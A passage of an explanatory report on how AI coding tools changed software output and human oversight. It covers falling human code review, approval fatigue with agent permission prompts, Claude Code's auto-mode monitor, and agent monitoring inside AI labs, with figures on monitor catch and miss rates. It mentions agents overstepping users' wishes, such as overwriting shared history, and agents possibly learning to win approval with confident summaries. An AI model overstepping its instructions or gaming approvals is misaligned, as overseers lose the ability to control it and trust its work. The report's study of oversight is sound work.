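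This works only if the adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues'. Their output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports the assumption. But if a developer decided to work harder in the same month they started using AI, the tools would still look more effective than they are.

### A doubling in the tenth month

The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, ten months after the order. The company had reached its target two months before the deadline.

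Little of the increase came with the order itself. In the researchers' simplest model, output rose by about 10% after June 2025 for reasons other than a developer's own use of AI, but this rise disappeared once they accounted for how much each developer had used the tools. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept growing with use. Their main estimate is that developers at April 2026 levels of use produced 1.46 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI. In a less strict comparison, output doubled after nine months of use.

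Estimates of the average increase after adoption range from 14% to 42%, depending on the method, and the two lowest are not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The increase grows with AI use, but this is hard to interpret because more productive developers may use AI more.

He and colleagues found no sign that developers split single changes into several small pull requests, which a target like this gives them a reason to do. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks make it unlikely that developers inflated the count, but they cannot show whether the extra code was useful.

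Adoption raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. Because the company placed no limits on AI use and had many new repositories, He and colleagues treat its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

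### Who read the code

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in April 2026 as in early 2025, partly because it had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew by only 50%, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. By April 2026, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
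| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total had tripled. Of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

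Approvals without comment held steady as a share of all pull requests, but rose from about 56% to 69% of those that a person reviewed. The median reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. This could be approval fatigue, but reviewers may also have read the changes carefully and found nothing wrong, or found that an AI reviewer had already pointed out the small problems.

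Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient with AI's work. Pull requests attributed to AI were as likely to receive a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

Human review did not get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took at least 63 hours from first commit (the first saved change) to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up by sending fewer changes through careful human review, and late in the study it began merging some with AI review and automatic approval.

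### What flat reversion rates can and cannot show

If lighter review had let through many more serious faults, programmers should have had to undo more changes through reversions, which are pull requests that restore the earlier code. Reversions per developer rose 1.4-fold, but pull requests rose 1.8-fold in the same analysis, so reversions fell slightly as a share of all pull requests.

The researchers also found that engineers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week of a merge if the merged change was attributed to AI. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, so they appear to have been more active in general rather than specifically repairing more faults.

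A less reassuring result is that bug-fixing pull requests grew 2.6 times per developer, faster than pull requests overall. Some may have cleared a backlog of old bugs, which would be a benefit of AI, and others may have repaired faults in new AI-written code. The researchers could not tell the two apart because they had no access to the company's list of reported bugs.

The evidence therefore counts against a sudden collapse in quality, but a slower decline could easily have gone unseen. A reversion happens only if somebody notices the fault and chooses to undo the change, so

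reversion rate = share of merged changes with a fault × share of those faults that somebody notices and undoes

The reversion rate can stay the same while more changes contain faults. In an invented example, 4% of merged changes contain a fault and programmers undo half of the faulty ones, so the reversion rate is 2%. If 5% contain a fault and programmers undo only 40% of those, the rate is still 2%. Both shifts could plausibly happen when people read less of the code, since fewer would know it well enough to recognise a fault. Programmers may also prefer to repair a fault with a further change instead of undoing the original, especially when AI makes repairs easy.

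Security faults are particularly unlikely to appear in these figures. If the discount box from the earlier example exposes customers' addresses to anyone who types an unusual code, it will still work for ordinary shoppers. Nobody has a reason to undo the change until an attacker or a security tester finds the fault, perhaps years later. Code that works but is hard to understand isn't reverted either, though it makes every later change slower and riskier.

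Total harm can also grow while the rate of serious faults stays flat. If the company merges three times as many changes at the same fault rate, its customers encounter three times as many serious faults.

None of this proves that quality fell. AI reviewers may have caught as many faults as the human reviewers they replaced, or the human reviews that disappeared may have been the least useful. Deciding between these possibilities would require knowing what share of faults each kind of reviewer caught, which the study did not measure.

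### Why the target did not reveal the change

The company's count of merged pull requests included those that nobody had reviewed. The count could therefore double while a growing share of the code went unread, and managers would have seen only success.

The measure also favoured lighter review. A reviewer who spends an afternoon on a colleague's code delays the merge and has less time for their own pull requests. Managers who route a change to automatic approval speed up the merge. He and colleagues count the shift to lighter review as part of AI's effect on output, so their estimates do not show how much output would have grown if human review had stayed at its old level.

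They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here the number of pull requests apparently still reflected real activity, but it had never measured review. They recommend that companies set targets for how much code people review and how thoroughly, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that people no longer read.

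They also cite research by Miller and colleagues on how ordering staff to be more productive can be self-defeating if they get no time to learn the tools. The slow growth at this company fits that warning, since the order had little effect until developers had used AI for months.

### More code, fewer extra releases

Pull requests are an intermediate product, and customers benefit only from software that a company releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the whole chain for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, before such tools were as widespread. These are their estimates for developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unsupervised:

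| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with only a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and zero means that it cannot do so at all.

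The consequences of such a low value are easy to calculate. Suppose a release depends equally on the amount of code *x* and the amount of human effort *h*, both set to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is

output = (½·*x*⁻³ + ½·*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If *x* doubles and *h* stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but any weights would produce a ceiling that only more human effort or automating the human stages can raise.

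The company in He's study removed some human review, which is one way to raise the limit on output, but nobody has shown that it released more useful software as a result. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces and found more new apps, but no increase in total use within three months of launch. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet.

Their data come mainly from public projects, leave out most software that companies build for internal use or for other businesses, and contain little direct evidence on quality. Still, a company that had measured only commits or pull requests would have greatly overestimated its gains. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) cites records from more than 10,000 developers that show a similar pattern. Merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, while measures of what their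 organisations delivered stayed flat.

### The trial that found a slowdown

The best-known evidence against large gains is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% confidence interval 2% to 39% longer).

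In August 2025, METR began repeating the experiment with newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original developers and 4% less for 47 new ones. Both results could be due to chance, and METR considers them unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. The experiment therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but cannot say how much more.

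Asking developers does not solve the problem, since participants in the first trial misjudged their own speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. METR staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they remembered the earlier trial.

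The slowdown and the doubling can both be true. METR's first trial timed single tasks in mature projects with early-2025 tools, while He and colleagues counted pull requests over many months and found the smallest gains in old code.

### A bottleneck or a duty?

Some companies conclude that human review is the obstacle. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe firms, including OpenAI and the software company StrongDM, that have built systems in which agents develop software with little or no human involvement. StrongDM tells its agents that humans must not review the code. By contrast, the security organisation OWASP and Debian, a volunteer project that maintains a free operating system, require human review of every pull request, citing security and the need for a person to be responsible.

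The case for removing human review is strongest where people already approve most changes without comment, because those reviews cause delay and may catch few faults. AI reviewers can check every change for known kinds of mistake without tiring.

But an AI reviewer may miss the same problems as the AI that wrote the code, particularly if both use the same model. It also cannot be held accountable for a decision. And a team that stops reading its code may lose the understanding it needs when something breaks. These are reasons to keep real human review, but they give little support to a rule that a tired reviewer can satisfy with one click.

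The dispute depends largely on what share of faults human and AI reviewers each catch. A company could measure this by planting known faults in some pull requests, counting how many each kind of reviewer finds, and removing the rest before release. It would also learn whether both miss the same faults.

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. Of those who answered the relevant question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. That suggests a sensible division of labour, in which AI finds the small errors and people judge whether the change is a good idea.

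Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This is only a correlation, and those with the heaviest load may have been the most likely to use AI. Developers found it most helpful when their organisation gave review proper time and support, and when code authors did more checking before asking for a review. Newman and colleagues recommend that code authors get an AI review and correct their work before a colleague sees it, which moves some of the effort back to the person who saved time by using AI.

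Human review of agents' code increased in public GitHub projects over roughly the period in which the company in He's study reduced its own. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that in mid-2025, more than half of the merged pull requests written by agents in these projects had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people.

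The improvement depends on what counts as review. For 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. Agents' code gets more independent review than human code if that developer counts as a reviewer of the agent, but less if they count as an author checking their own work.

### Amazon's outages

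In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done the opposite of the company in He's study and added human approval. Amazon denies it.

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. An internal document for a meeting about the incidents named AI-assisted changes as a factor in a pattern going back months, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions. In a note reported by CNBC, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote that safeguards for using generative AI were not yet fully established and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the site.

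*Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that the Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Amazon says reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools are false. It says only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims. Amazon had also disputed an earlier report by the newspaper that AI coding tools caused outages at its cloud division. It acknowledged one limited disruption in December 2025 but blamed a user's error in setting access controls, GeekWire reported.

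It is therefore well documented that Amazon's managers discussed tighter controls, but not that the sign-off rule ever took effect.

In Amazon's own account of the one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon says the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had allowed one user's error to spread too far. These explanations can both be true, since the engineer over-relied on the tool and a better safeguard would have contained the damage.

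A sign-off rule for AI-assisted changes might not have prevented this. The rule depends on staff declaring their use of AI, and the engineer might not have thought of the change as AI-assisted because AI had not written the code. A senior engineer would also have needed to know that the wiki page was out of date. With many such changes to approve each day, senior engineers could approve most of them without comment, like the reviewers in He's study. Amazon says it has since updated its internal guidance. Limiting how far any single change can spread would also help, even when the reviewer misses the mistake.

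## Permission prompts for coding agents

A coding agent runs commands on the programmer's computer while it works, so it can do damage before anyone reviews its code. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt before a risky action and wait for the programmer to approve or refuse it. Much of the evidence on how well these prompts work comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code.

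### What the prompt asks

Suppose a programmer tells an agent to fix a failing test. The agent may read some files, edit two of them, install a missing package and run the test again. It does much of this through shell commands, which are typed instructions that can delete a folder as easily as list its contents.

In Manual mode, Claude Code pauses before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user sees the proposed action and approves or refuses it. Users can also click "don't ask again", write allow-rules that approve certain commands in advance, or switch off the prompts altogether.

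Even an attentive user can find a prompt hard to judge. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative (a few involved both). The study covers only cases where damage occurred, so it cannot show how often prompts prevented it.

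### Approving by habit

Permission prompts tend to cause approval fatigue, because a user may face dozens or hundreds of them a day. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If 97 of every 100 commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. It contrasts the 97% approval rate for permission prompts with the 39% of cases in which users reject Claude Code's plan for a whole task. Users may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so the two rates measure different things. But the contrast does show that users sometimes disagree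 with Claude Code when it asks about something they have an opinion on.

Many users have chosen to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules are very broad. Some allow any shell command, and many more allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because the agent can write a program to do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

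Independent researchers found similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

| How respondents handle permission requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |
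| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Check requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges more carefully | 76.6% |

One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the aim of working faster. The last row of the table suggests a sensible strategy of clicking through routine requests and saving attention for dangerous ones, but this works only if people notice the dangerous ones.

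### One dangerous command per tester

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 people it hired through a research company for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

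Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a separate AI model checks proposed actions and blocks those it judges too risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 (89.0%).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but Anthropic does not say whether it placed the dangerous commands at random. If it did not, careless testers may have been more likely to see them late, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

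### What a person adds to the automated check

Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode had allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

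If a company used auto mode and also had these testers review every command, it would stop 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The gain is tiny mainly because the testers caught so few commands. They also did worse on the 116 commands that auto mode missed, catching only 6. If their catches had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught 13.6% of the 116, or about 16, and the combined catch rate would have been 90.5%. Chance alone would rarely produce a number as low as 6, so some commands were probably hard for both the testers and auto mode to recognise as harmful.

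The experiment counted only dangerous commands, so it gives no false override rate, which the review formula also requires. In production, users reject 3% of prompts, so they wrongly reject at most 3% of the commands they see. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. The two figures come from different sets of commands, but they don't suggest that auto mode achieves its high catch rate by blocking everything.

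### How far to trust these figures

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default. It also sells models for long-running work, and customers can use them more easily if nobody has to approve each step. An independent team should repeat the experiment and publish its list of dangerous commands.

The choice of test commands matters because the automated check may catch "clearly dangerous" ones more easily than others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a harder test, using 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. An earlier version of the check missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

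In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had flagged the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history. The user knows better than any software that they did not mean this, and so, like the Allegheny hotline staff, has information that the system lacks. The testers in the August experiment had no project of their own, so they had little chance to use such information.

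The testers also had little to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 30.8% of respondents said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, and some interviewees paid less attention when the agent ran in an isolated environment. Programmers protecting their own company's database might therefore catch more than 13.6%. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

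Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026, using accounts that had agreed to share their data. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged and had a model grade how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

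This comparison is much weaker evidence than the experiment, because the flagged sessions may not represent the rest. Suppose, for example, that each mode has 10 seriously harmful sessions in every 10,000, and that the safety systems flag all of them. If they flag 160 sessions under manual approval and 420 under auto mode, the harmful share of flagged sessions is 6.3% under manual approval and 2.4% under auto mode, although both modes are equally safe. Users also choose their mode, so the two groups may do different work. And if the grading model misses the same kinds of harm as the automated check, it will overlook the harm that the check let through.

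An independent experiment found no such advantage for automated review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a professional software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, a second relied on automated review, and a third set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

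The third group blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Approving each action blocked about 6 points more than automated review, though a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, so they had little time to tire, and they had been told what the agent was supposed to do.

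The two experiments are compatible. Anthropic's is strong evidence that software catches blatantly dangerous commands far more reliably than a person who has been clicking through prompts, since none of the objections easily explains a 75-point gap. Yan's suggests that people can still compete with software when the danger is that a command goes against their own wishes and they see few prompts.

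### Do experienced users supervise in another way?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives a more favourable account of users who stop approving individual actions. Among people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code, about 20% of sessions used automatic approval for every action. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

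The interruptions are weak evidence of vigilance. The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" than new ones. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Anthropic's classification of the reasons for interruptions found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Neither reason shows that the user had spotted a danger. An interruption can also come too late, since the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and a command can delete a folder in under a second.

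In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers, for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers set limits in advance, worked out plans with the agent and checked its output afterwards, but they rarely monitored it while it ran. Many gave it small tasks, which made monitoring less necessary.

They also used four shortcuts when they checked the agent's work:

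- **They treated the plan as a record of what the agent did.** One developer read the plan and did not care what happened between it and the result. An agent can depart from its plan, so a user who carefully rejects bad plans may still miss a bad action.
- **They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.** This depends on the quality of the tests, which the agent may have written itself.
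- **They skimmed.** Developers glanced at summaries, file names and the agent's explanations for anything that looked odd.
- **They trusted the agent most where they knew least.** A developer working with an unfamiliar code library said, "I never used it, so yes you are right!" Another had more confidence when two agents agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to more information than anyone can read, rather than as laziness. The interviews show that developers who approve fewer prompts do not necessarily watch the agent more closely. They cannot show how common each shortcut is now, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' own company and the tools have changed since 2025.

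### Handing routine approvals to software

One response to approval fatigue is to stop asking people about routine actions. Since 14 August 2026, Anthropic has made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. As Anthropic described it in March, the check works in stages:

1. Reading files and editing files inside the project go ahead without a check, because neither is likely to cause lasting harm.
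2. For other actions, such as most shell commands, a fast filter decides whether to allow the action or look more closely. It errs on the side of caution and flags 8.5% of harmless actions.
3. The model then reasons through each flagged action before it decides. This reduces the false alarms to 0.4%, but raises the share of missed dangerous actions in the 52 real cases from 6.6% to 17%.
4. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user takes over.

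The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest allow-rules, which would otherwise let the most dangerous commands bypass the check.

Another way to reduce the number of prompts is a sandbox, an isolated environment where a command can do only limited damage. Anthropic says sandboxing cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, a figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). If its limits are set correctly, a sandbox protects the user even when nobody recognises a command as dangerous. But it hinders work that requires the network or another machine.

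If auto mode consistently misjudges a certain kind of command as safe, it will let that command through for every customer, because they all rely on the same automated check. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but this doesn't resolve how to keep those reviewers attentive.

### Giving the reviewer a better task

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" and want to redesign the reviewer's job. Users trying to finish their own work must also judge each of the agent's steps, foresee its consequences and keep track of the plan. Routine approvals encourage quick, automatic decisions, and people do not easily switch to careful analysis when an unusual request appears. Over months, they may also lose the skills to recognise a mistake, as Bainbridge warned about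 plant operators.

Mitchell and colleagues add that poor review could make the agents worse. Companies may use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. If tired users approve any action that comes with a confident summary, training could favour confident summaries over correct actions. The agent's mistakes would then be even harder for users to see. The risk is plausible, but the paper does not show that this has happened.

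The evidence is better for the short-term part of the argument than for the long-term part. The fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits a loss of attention, since 50 prompts are too few for anyone to lose a professional skill. Mitchell and colleagues base their case for lasting damage to judgement mostly on research into other kinds of automation and AI use. The colonoscopy studies show how hard it is to establish such damage even when researchers can measure performance directly.

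They propose changes to both the software and the workplace:

- **Ask less often, about larger units of work.** The agent works within fixed limits and presents a finished batch of related changes for approval, after software has checked whatever does not need human judgement.
- **Make the reviewer think before an important approval.** They might write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as which assumption the approval depends on.
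- **Protect attention and skill.** Employers can schedule breaks, rotate reviewers, and have them regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **Change the incentives.** The reviewer should not be someone who benefits from a quick approval, and managers should not set output targets that punish careful checking.

Mitchell and colleagues question the expectation that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns a document for the user to assess, they argue, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, because reading them takes attention and people often trust them too readily.

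Few of these proposals have been tested on people supervising agents, and some similar measures have failed. The on-screen reminder to verify made no difference to Skitka's students. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, yet approved more of the unwanted actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 were approved by a person at the time. Yan's groups differed in several ways, so the smaller number of prompts may not have caused the extra approvals, but it did not guarantee better decisions.

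Automated checks and a redesigned human task can work together. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks before human review, and Anthropic's figures on plans suggest where a person's opinion is still useful. A company could leave individual commands to software and ask its programmers to review the plan, any irreversible action, and cases where the software cannot tell what the user wanted.

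The company could test whether its programmers still notice danger by planting errors in the agent's requests, just as it could plant faults in pull requests. Mitchell and colleagues propose such tests. The company would in effect repeat Anthropic's experiment with its own staff and projects. It could also count how often staff refuse safe commands. Staff would need to know that the tests exist and that managers will not use the results in performance reviews. Otherwise they may learn to refuse anything unusual to protect their scores.

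## AI companies supervising their own agents

AI companies use agents to write much of the code and run many of the experiments behind their next models. Their staff therefore face the same reviewing problems as staff at other software firms. They also risk approving a flaw that carries over into a trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and can require another round of training to remove.

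### How much of the work agents do

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's model, Claude, had written more than 80% of the code merged into production in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude, and it is probably too low, because the tracking has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

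In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added figures on research, using a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. At the second-highest level, the AI "leads", meaning that it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. About 30,000 agents ran at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

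The 26% figure is Claude's own estimate. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains that Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then investigated how staff had done each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to judge AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The steep rise may also exaggerate the change, since a small improvement can move a whole category of work from "collaborates" to "leads".

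OpenAI publishes figures on how often people have to help its agents. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This could mean staff watch long tasks closely, or only that agents often get stuck and ask for help.

All of these figures are self-reported. The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had access to internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Both estimates are very uncertain, and the true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno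 a la IA* (2026). Staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous work.

Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing the evidence would have given other developers a roadmap for going faster. The assessment also measured the speed of research, which is weak evidence of how many of the agents' errors staff catch.

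### What staff say about supervising

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53, and examined records of how staff used Claude Code. Most used Claude constantly, but more than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work. They delegated tasks that were easy to check or unimportant, and kept those that needed judgement.

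Some staff worried about what the study calls a paradox of supervision. Using Claude well requires checking its work, which takes the coding skills that people may lose by relying on it. Bainbridge described the same problem in process plants. The study recorded these worries but, unlike the colonoscopy research, did not test the staff's skills.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI can stop programmers from learning a skill in the first place. Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran randomised experiments with developers who were learning a new programming library. Those who used AI were then worse at understanding the concepts, reading code and finding faults, and were not significantly faster on average. This matters for a company whose future reviewers are learning the job now, though experienced engineers may be affected differently.

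By 2026 some staff at AI companies were saying that they were losing their understanding of their daily work. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything broke, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looked at raw code and that researchers were losing the ability and will to take ownership of work driven by models. These are individual remarks, and worried people may be more likely to speak up.

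Staff surveys can also give false reassurance. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) judged that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

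### What reaches a human reviewer

Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website, all of which had got past the checks in place at the time. But the test included only known bugs, and Anthropic does not report a false-alarm rate.

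Other software monitors the agents. One monitor checks every action on the internal platform before it takes effect. In August it blocked more than 21,000 of over a billion decisions, or about 1 in 47,000. A second system examines transcripts of finished work. Mint reports that it flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those go to a person.

Business Today reports that one to two transcripts per 1,000 are flagged, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. Human reviewers in this system therefore see about one in every one to two million transcripts. Staff also see agents' output outside this review system, during their own work.

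Because so few cases reach a person, the automated ranking matters more than the reviewer's alertness. In a hypothetical example, the software flags 90% of serious cases and ranks half of those among the week's top 50, and reviewers recognise 90% of the serious cases they see. They would then catch 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 41%, of all serious cases. Perfect reviewers would catch only 45%. Reviewing only the top 50 spares people the volume of requests that causes approval fatigue, but they never see the cases ranked lower.

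A low rate of blocked actions cannot show that the system works. If agents rarely try anything dangerous, both a good monitor and one that misses most dangerous actions will block very little.

### Human review of AI research code on GitHub

Neither company publishes how much of its agent-written code people read. Bodkin and colleagues therefore looked at 2,135 public repositories from 224 organisations on GitHub that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with October 2025 to June 2026.

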